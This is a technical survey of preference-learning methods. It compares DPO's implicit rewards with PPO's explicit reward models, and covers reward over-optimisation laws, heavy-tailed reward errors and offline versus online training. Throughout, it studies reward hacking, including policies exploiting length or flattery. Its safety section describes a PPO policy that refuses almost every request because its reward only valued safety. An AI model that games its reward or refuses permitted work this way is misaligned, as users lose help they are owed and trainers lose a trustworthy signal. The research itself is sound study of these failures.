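Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same data. They used three models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three training datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons). They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and training dataset.

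| Test data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| Five other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

On the other datasets, the explicit reward scored higher in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. But both kinds of reward lost more than 10 points, much more than the difference between them. Some of that loss may reflect disagreement between labellers, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled the other two training datasets.

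The implicit reward did better on some individual tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smaller Gemma model's implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate on UltraFeedback than its explicit reward. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, compared with 56.3% for the explicit reward. The explicit reward did better on RewardBench after training on either of the other two datasets.

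Most of these tests change the prompts and responses together. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues ran further tests with the smaller Gemma model. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. To test new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used responses from two versions of a Llama 3 model. The explicit reward was more accurate in both cases. The second test separates the two changes better, because in the first the news summaries were new responses as well as answers to new prompts.

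The difference also affected training. After two more rounds of DPO on fresh samples, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% when the explicit reward labelled the samples and 11.1% when the implicit one did.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way each reward is computed. An explicit reward model condenses the prompt and the whole response into one hidden embedding, $h$, and takes its inner product with a learned vector $u$. If training changes only $u$, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response $y$ by

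$$\Delta r(y)\ \propto\ h_y\cdot\big(h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\big)$$

A response's reward rises if its embedding is more similar to the preferred response's embedding than to the rejected one's. Hidden embeddings partly encode meaning, so a good answer's reward can rise even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so it also matters which tokens the response contains. Suppose training changes only the tokens' own vectors, the unembeddings. The effect of the preferred response on $y$ is then a sum over pairs of positions, one from each response. Each pair contributes the inner product of its two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient:

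$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-p_b(a)-p_a(b)+\sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v)$$

Here $a$ is the token in $y$, $b$ is the token in the preferred response, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token distributions at those positions. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match but can be negative if they differ, especially if each was likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 15% and "Never" 5%, and a DPO step trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If the step raises the logit of "Yes" by $g$ and lowers that of "No" by $g$, the toy model's formula gives a fall of $0.35\,g$ in the log-probabilities of both "Sure" and "Never", even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". An explicit reward model whose embeddings measure agreement would raise the score of "Sure" and lower that of "Never".

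Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed hidden embeddings. An implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however good the embeddings are. But an explicit reward can rank unseen tokens correctly if the direction in embedding space that best separates preferred from rejected training responses also separates the unseen ones.

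Assuming fixed embeddings excludes the effect that raised the probability of "Yes" when the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". That effect might also help an implicit reward recognise synonyms, so the experiments, which train all the weights, are needed to show that the conclusion still holds.

In the first experiment, four small models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards remained 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%, favouring disagreement almost every time. The theorem predicts 50%, the same as guessing, so the reversal must come from effects it leaves out, such as interactions between the tokens of longer responses. The test is extreme because training included only eight distinct responses.

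In the second experiment, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters learned from either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
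| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit rewards were more accurate when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. But after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code, so they are not always worse on unfamiliar material. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

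The two papers disagree on some points. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, and their smaller Gemma model's explicit reward scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning tests, against 71.7% for the implicit one. On UltraFeedback's held-out pairs, they found gaps of less than 3 points between the two rewards, compared with more than 10 in the table above. How much better the explicit reward does, and sometimes whether it does better at all, therefore seems to depend on the models and training settings. But both papers find that explicit rewards are better at judging new responses to familiar prompts.

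### Ranking answers and writing them

An older explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues show that a model can recognise correct answers without being able to write them. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the implicit reward scores every correct answer above every incorrect one by $\delta$, but the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If correct answers started with a total probability of $10^{-20}$, the policy would still almost never write one.

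An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy when trained as an implicit reward model and 98.0% when trained as an explicit one. The implicit reward model didn't generate any valid routes when used as a policy.

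The original DPO paper tested policies on writing summaries rather than ranking responses. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies with DPO and PPO to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, where a policy always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and the PPO policy's in 26%. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts.

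Lin and colleagues also tested the shift from Reddit to news, and the explicit reward did better in their ranking test. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, and PPO may not make good use of an accurate reward.

The news test is also limited evidence, because it covers only one base model, one PPO setup and one pair of datasets, and the paper reports the win rates without margins of error. DPO was already ahead on Reddit posts, by 61% to 57%, so part of its lead on news may reflect a better-trained policy instead of better generalisation. The result is a counterexample to the idea that DPO always transfers worse to new prompts, but it doesn't isolate how either method handles new responses to familiar prompts. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as initial evidence and call for a more comprehensive study.

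### Training on text without labels

An explicit reward model can score any text, so developers can use it to train a policy on responses and prompts that nobody has labelled. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* calls these out-of-preference data and tests their value on synthetic problems where the policy makes one choice for each prompt. DPO learned only from the labelled pairs, while a second method trained a reward model on those pairs and then optimised the policy on its own responses. Adding new, unlabelled prompts to the second method gave the best results. Enough out-of-preference data helped significantly even when the policy started with a good representation of the problem.

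Extra prompts can help if the reward follows a general pattern that the policy has not yet learned to apply everywhere. For example, comparisons on 100 questions might be enough to train a reward model to score direct answers higher. The reward model could then score the policy's answers to 10,000 other questions, whereas DPO's loss has no term for those questions.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested whether sampling helps when training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for the offline and online versions, so that only the training data differed. The offline version learned from pairs of summaries that people had labelled. The online version sampled 25 summaries of each post, scored them with an explicit reward model trained on the same human labels, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair.

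Online training gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed about the same as the amount of preference data varied. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, a much smaller effect than in the synthetic problems.

The gain from sampling is surprising, since a reward model trained on the same comparisons adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues confirm that online and offline training have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards. The gain must therefore come from imperfect optimisation or from how networks learn from limited data.

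### The argument that checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that, for many tasks, a rule for judging answers is simpler than a rule for producing them. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every point. If networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples, the preference pairs may be enough to learn the reward but not enough to learn the policy directly. In that case, training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

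DPO's implicit reward doesn't avoid the harder problem, because it is made of the policy's own token probabilities. In the simplest case, with $\beta=1$ and a penalty that favours spreading probability evenly, the optimal policy's logit for token $a$ after text $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a}e^{r(y)}$$

The sum covers every complete response that begins with $s$ followed by $a$, so the logit depends on everything that could follow $a$, even if $r$ is a simple rule.

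Several results fit this argument. Explicit reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than implicit rewards trained from the same starting model, and they were better at picking the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

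Swamy and colleagues then tried two tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training didn't improve the policy, but another pass of offline training did, so the policy had not reached its limit.

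The results of these two tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a preference dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller benefit from sampling. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has to predict the wording of a summary it isn't given. If it predicts badly, its labels won't help the policy, however hard or easy the summary is to write.

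The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is a more direct challenge, because the implicit reward learned to check routes very accurately even though generating them is much harder. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference in difficulty may help explain why DPO often produces worse policies than reinforcement learning, but they reject it as the reason implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. Swamy and colleagues use it to explain both, though they present their hypothesis only as the one with the least evidence against it.

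### Extrapolation through shared features

DPO can sometimes find a response better than any in its data without sampling or a separate reward model. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses and two features. The table shows a version in which the true reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and labellers compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$.

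| Response | Features | True reward | Probability at DPO's optimum, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| $y_2$ | ½, ½ | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| $y_3$ | 0, 1 | 10 | 98.9% |

The logits here must be weighted sums of the features, and the features of $y_2$ are halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_3$, so a reward gap of 4.5 between $y_1$ and $y_2$ implies the same gap between $y_2$ and $y_3$. Both responses in the data, including the preferred one, lose nearly all their probability, and the policy is much better as a result. If each response had a separate logit, the data would not determine the probability of $y_3$.

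Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The preference data covered 50 of the responses but not the best one. Both DPO and an online method with an explicit reward model made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely.

They then removed the features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, with preference data for half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although their rewards were random and many were bad. This was unexpected, because unseen responses in the toy model become less likely if all responses start with equal probability. The rise probably comes from another detail of the experiment, such as how the policy calculates its probabilities. Without shared features, DPO has no basis for telling good unseen responses from bad ones. The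 theorem by Pan and colleagues that DPO doesn't change unseen responses also omits shared features.

Shared features lead to good extrapolation only if the true reward depends on them as the policy's implicit reward does. Suppose the second feature measures length, and people prefer a medium answer to a short one but dislike very long answers. The comparison between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would be the same, so DPO would still make the longest answer dominant. An explicit reward model limited to the same two features would also give that answer the highest score, so PPO would reinforce it whenever the policy sampled it.

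## How each method exploits errors in its reward

PPO can exploit an error in its reward model once the policy samples an overrated response and an update reinforces that response. DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so an error in that reward changes the model's behaviour immediately.

### An overrated response with a probability of one in 100 million

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 100 million attempts. The response is no better than the others, which all score 0, but the reward model gives it 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies its weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million:

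$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{10^{-8}\,e^{20}}{(1-10^{-8})+10^{-8}\,e^{20}}\approx\frac{4.85}{5.85}\approx 83\%$$

This calculation already includes the KL penalty. The policy writes the response 83% of the time, which gives it a mean reward of 1.66 and a penalty of 1.48, so it scores 0.18 on the shared objective, compared with 0 for the reference model. The outcome is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, the policy writes the response only 0.02% of the time.

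PPO may never reach this optimum. At the start of training, the policy draws the response once in 100 million samples on average, so a run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of drawing it. Even with the exact expected gradient and a learning rate of 1, the response's probability would take tens of millions of steps to rise that far in the toy model. A short run is safe from this error only because it takes too few samples to draw the response.

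### How PPO can find the response sooner

These estimates assume that the policy must sample the whole response before PPO can reinforce any part of it. Suppose instead that the response combines four unusual features, such as great length and flattery. Each occurs independently in 1% of the reference model's responses, and the reward model adds 0.5 for each. PPO can then reinforce each feature separately, because the policy samples it often enough. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would give each feature a probability of 60% and write the full combination 13% of the time, 13 million times as often as the reference model. If the reward model gives a high score only when all four features occur together, PPO can't reinforce them separately.

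Shared weights and repeated small steps shorten the search in a similar way. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, reinforcing the longest answers in one batch makes the next batch longer, until the policy writes answers that the reference model would almost never produce. Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, would need around 100 million samples to find the rare response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares this method with PPO. Under best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial model grows roughly with $\log n$. In PPO without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

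### Errors in DPO's implicit reward

By the definition of the implicit reward, $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{h_\pi(x,y)/\beta}$ holds at every step of training, not only at the optimum. So if DPO's updates raise the rare response's implicit reward to 1.82 with $\beta=0.1$, the policy writes that response 83% of the time, without having had to sample it first.

PPO selects for reward errors because, among equally good responses that the policy samples, the most overrated ones gain the most probability. An error in an explicit reward can therefore stay harmless for a long time while the policy rarely samples the responses it affects, then have a quickly growing effect once the policy starts to sample them. DPO doesn't search for overrated responses, since the probabilities of responses outside its dataset change only as a side effect of training. However, it can move probability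 to a bad response at any point in training, and it doesn't draw later samples that could correct the mistake.

Sampling clearly helps when the reward is accurate. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on a task that requires answers in a fixed format. DPO had trouble keeping to the format at low values of $\beta$, but GRPO had a 100% success rate even without a KL penalty. Each badly formatted answer that GRPO sampled earned a reward of −1, which pushed the policy back to the format. The comparison used the same values of $\beta$ for both methods, but the policies may still have moved different distances from the reference model.

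### The over-optimisation law for reinforcement learning

Measuring exploitation requires a separate measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then ran PPO on a small model's scores while tracking the large model's score, which they call the gold reward. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold reward followed

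$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, so this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting level when $d$ is 2.7 times as large, which corresponds to a KL divergence 7.4 times as large. The formula cannot hold close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller fitted $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

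Random errors alone would not necessarily make the gold reward fall. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing responses with higher scores always raises the expected true reward. The fraction of the measured gain that is real equals the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors and true rewards have equal variance, half of the gain is real, however far optimisation goes. Since the gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors had a different distribution or that something else caused the fall.

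Their law does not describe how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified problem in which different responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, a policy can raise the mean reward by at most

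$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the policy uses the comparisons, so it covers DPO as well as PPO. If $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 24% when data is the bottleneck. A KL divergence beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ does not raise it at all, but gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

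Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. They selected or reweighted 8,192 stored responses per prompt and did not train a policy, so their results provide little evidence about errors on responses as rare as one in 100 million.

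### Over-optimisation without an explicit reward model

Direct methods can also reduce true quality. Rafailov and colleagues, who made the null-space argument about undetermined responses, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When $\beta$ was low, most of the largest models did best after 25% of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without repeated training on the same pairs.

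The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, which fits the argument that IPO's finite target controls KL divergence better than DPO's loss does. Among models of the same size, neither DPO's training loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate, so both are poor warnings of a falling win rate.

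The law for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the law. The fit is therefore good evidence that quality rises and falls in a similar way under both kinds of training, but weak evidence that the cause is the same.

To test whether the policies exploited length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted

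$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\approx\gamma\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length and $\gamma$ is a fitted constant. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for policies that stayed closer to the reference model. Their hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features. The pattern suggests that length is not the main cause of the decline at low $\beta$, where it explained less. Penalising length during training also failed to stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

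### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL penalty can fail completely if very large reward errors are common enough. The measured reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

For example, suppose the chance that a response from the reference model has an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy could write responses with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave like the reference model. This would raise its mean reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.08 nats. Writing responses with errors above one million in 0.001% of cases would also raise the mean reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$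 instead, the first policy would have a KL divergence of 9.9 nats, and choosing more extreme errors less often would not reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the reference model in the limit, because nearly all of their responses are the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

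The first theorem does not show that PPO would find the bad policies, and they cannot exist if the reward is bounded. The second theorem assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues think does not hold in practice. The earlier response with a probability of one in 100 million is an example of exploitation without heavy tails, because its error is only 2.

They then examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. A policy that wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama 2 and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. This makes catastrophic failure unlikely for that model, but other reward models could have heavier tails.

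The heavy-tail argument does not apply to DPO's implicit reward $h_\pi$. The average of $e^{h_\pi/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1 (or less, if the reference model gives some responses zero probability). The chance that one of these responses has an implicit reward above $t$ is therefore at most $e^{-t/\beta}$. DPO still over-optimises, even though this bound means its implicit reward is always light-tailed under the reference model.

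### Responses with too few comparisons

Some reward errors come from chance in the labels, especially for responses that appear in few comparisons. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can harm a policy. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins its few comparisons by chance, and training makes the policy produce it too often. In Type II, a good response loses by chance, and training makes the policy produce it too rarely, even if the starting model already wrote it often.

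A response whose reward is 1 lower than its rival's still wins 27% of the time. If it appears only once and wins, no other comparison can correct that result. For any dataset size, Rashidinejad and Tian construct a problem with three responses in which DPO has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. IPO and χPO, which uses a χ² penalty, also fail, although the proof for χPO covers only $\beta$ up to 1/3. The best responses are well covered, and the example does not rely on infinite rewards or a zero reference probability.

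A KL penalty does not fix this, because the penalty depends on how far the policy is from the reference model, not on how many labels a response has. χPO's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the reference model generated the responses in each pair. PPO is also vulnerable to both types, because its reward model is trained on the same labels.

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method called POWER to counter Type I. It searches for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward that still fits the labels. In practice, it uses a preference loss on length-adjusted log-probabilities plus a supervised term on preferred responses. POWER finds the best policy in their Type I example but fails in their Type II example.

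They counter Type II by letting the labels change during training. Each pair starts with its recorded label, and the label then moves towards the value at which the pair would produce no gradient. A rare pair changes the policy slowly, so its label adapts first and the policy stays near its starting preferences. A common pair changes the policy before its label has moved far.

The tests used two sets of prompts and Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Training started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning when other models had written the pairs, and from a finished chat model when that model had written the pairs itself. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

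| Prompts and source of the pairs | DPO | χPO | POWER | POWER with changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, other models | 18.5% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, starting model | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, other models | 22.5% | 13.2% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, starting model | 44.2% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on pairs from other models, where its guarantee doesn't apply. POWER with changing labels did best in all four settings, but part of its gain may come from adjusting for length. SimPO, which also adjusts for length but has no supervised term or changing labels, scored 25.4% in the first setting, well above DPO. The win rates measure overall quality, so they don't show directly how much of the gain came from avoiding either type of reward hacking.

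### Reweighting old pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute over-optimisation in offline methods to a KL control that weakens as the policy changes. Let $\rho$ be the margin between the two implicit rewards, divided by $\beta$. Near the start of training, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

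$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\rho+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2$$

The term in $\rho$ widens the gap between the responses, and the term in $\rho^2$ limits it. When the current policy generates the pairs, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. When the pairs come from the reference model, the directions match only approximately, and only while the policy remains close to that model. In an example with four responses and a small $\beta$, the two gradients could point in partly opposite directions.

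Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

with a cap on $w$ to stop a few pairs from dominating. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 5, the weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further effect. This can stop training before likelihood displacement goes too far. However, reweighting adds no information about unseen responses, so it can't identify a bad response that has already gained probability.

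Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO avoided this decline, levelling off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, and χPO also resisted it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO's win rate was 6.3%, between DPO's 5.8% and χPO's 6.9%.

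### Pessimism offline and optimism online

An offline method cannot test a response outside its data, which is a reason to assume the response is worse than its estimated reward (pessimism). An online method with a reliable judge can sample the response and have it labelled, which is a reason to try it (optimism). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that can use one added term for both. Offline, the term pulls the policy towards a chosen distribution, such as that of the preferred responses, and online it pushes the policy away from one.

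Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, prove that in both the offline and online settings the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The offline result requires the data to cover the best policy, and both results allow for a limited number of corrupted labels. Their method also models label errors and penalises length.

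In an offline experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, pessimism alone lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from DPO's 6.3% to 5.5%. The length penalty alone raised it to 7.3%, and all three changes together raised it to 7.6%. These differences are small. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training of reasoning models amplifies reward hacking during later online training.

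Optimism is also risky when a fixed reward model scores the responses, because optimism encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses, which the reward model is more likely to score incorrectly.

### Online and offline training at equal KL divergence

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how much sampling matters by comparing offline and online training. Both versions used the IPO loss and differed only in the source of the responses. The offline version trained on stored pairs, while the online version trained on the policy's own responses, labelled by a preference model trained on the same stored pairs. The researchers evaluated the results with a separate "golden" preference model.

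In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates on all four datasets rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, whether training was online or offline. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rates were also higher, by a larger margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and general chat. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because they tried many settings for it but used one fixed set for online training.

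In experiments comparing online and offline training, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the performance gap, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline training improved when the response pairs came from a model close to the starting policy. The offline policies were better than the online ones at classifying which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses.

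Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because PPO reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The warning applies less to this experiment, where both versions used the same loss. Because they shared a loss, the experiment shows an advantage of fresh samples rather than of PPO itself, which also differs from IPO in its value model, clipping and use of numerical scores.

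## What direct comparisons of PPO and DPO found

PPO differs from standard DPO in that it draws fresh samples, uses an explicit reward model and has a different loss, so a better score for one method doesn't show which difference produced it. Xu et al. and Ivison, Wang et al. (2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*) compared the two as complete methods. Tang et al. and Tajwar, Singh et al. (2024, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*) separated the source of the samples from the loss. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025, *Humanline*) tried to get the benefits of online training from a fixed dataset.

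| Study | Held equal | Differed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Starting model, preference pairs | Fresh samples, reward model, loss | Average quality and safety |
| Xu and colleagues, programming | Starting model | All of the above, and the feedback itself | Share of problems solved |
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model, preference pairs, prompts | Fresh samples, reward model, loss | Average benchmark scores |
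| Tajwar and colleagues | Starting model, and either the loss or the data | Age of the samples, or the loss | Reward, including when the best responses are rare |
| Tang and colleagues | Starting model, original pairs, loss | Source and order of the samples | Win rate at equal KL divergence |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting model, number of examples, labelling model | Source of the samples, clipping, reference model | Win rate |

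Online training took more computing time than offline training in all of these comparisons. The policies in the four studies from 2024 had at most 34 billion parameters and came from older model families such as Llama 2 and Pythia. Their scores are outdated, but the mechanisms the studies tested are still relevant.

### Safety and dialogue

For their safety test, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They applied both methods to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained on another dataset to follow instructions. The safety rate below is the share of responses that the dataset's official evaluation models rate as safe. The helpfulness score is relative to a model released with the dataset.

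| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

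Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's low safety rate to the mismatch between the starting model's responses and those in the preference pairs. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses reduces this mismatch, and it raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Part of that gain may instead come from the extra fine-tuning teaching safe answers directly.

Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe helped DPO further but lowered PPO's safety rate from 99.5% to 92.6%. This may be because a reward model can learn from such pairs which kinds of harm are worse, while DPO may make one of the unsafe responses more likely.

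When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs in which both responses were safe, PPO did worse than DPO. PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04. The policy often refused to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned only about safety, and a refusal is always safe. This is a clear example of reward exploitation. The comparison with DPO is inexact because PPO seems to have started from the original model and DPO from the version with extra fine-tuning.

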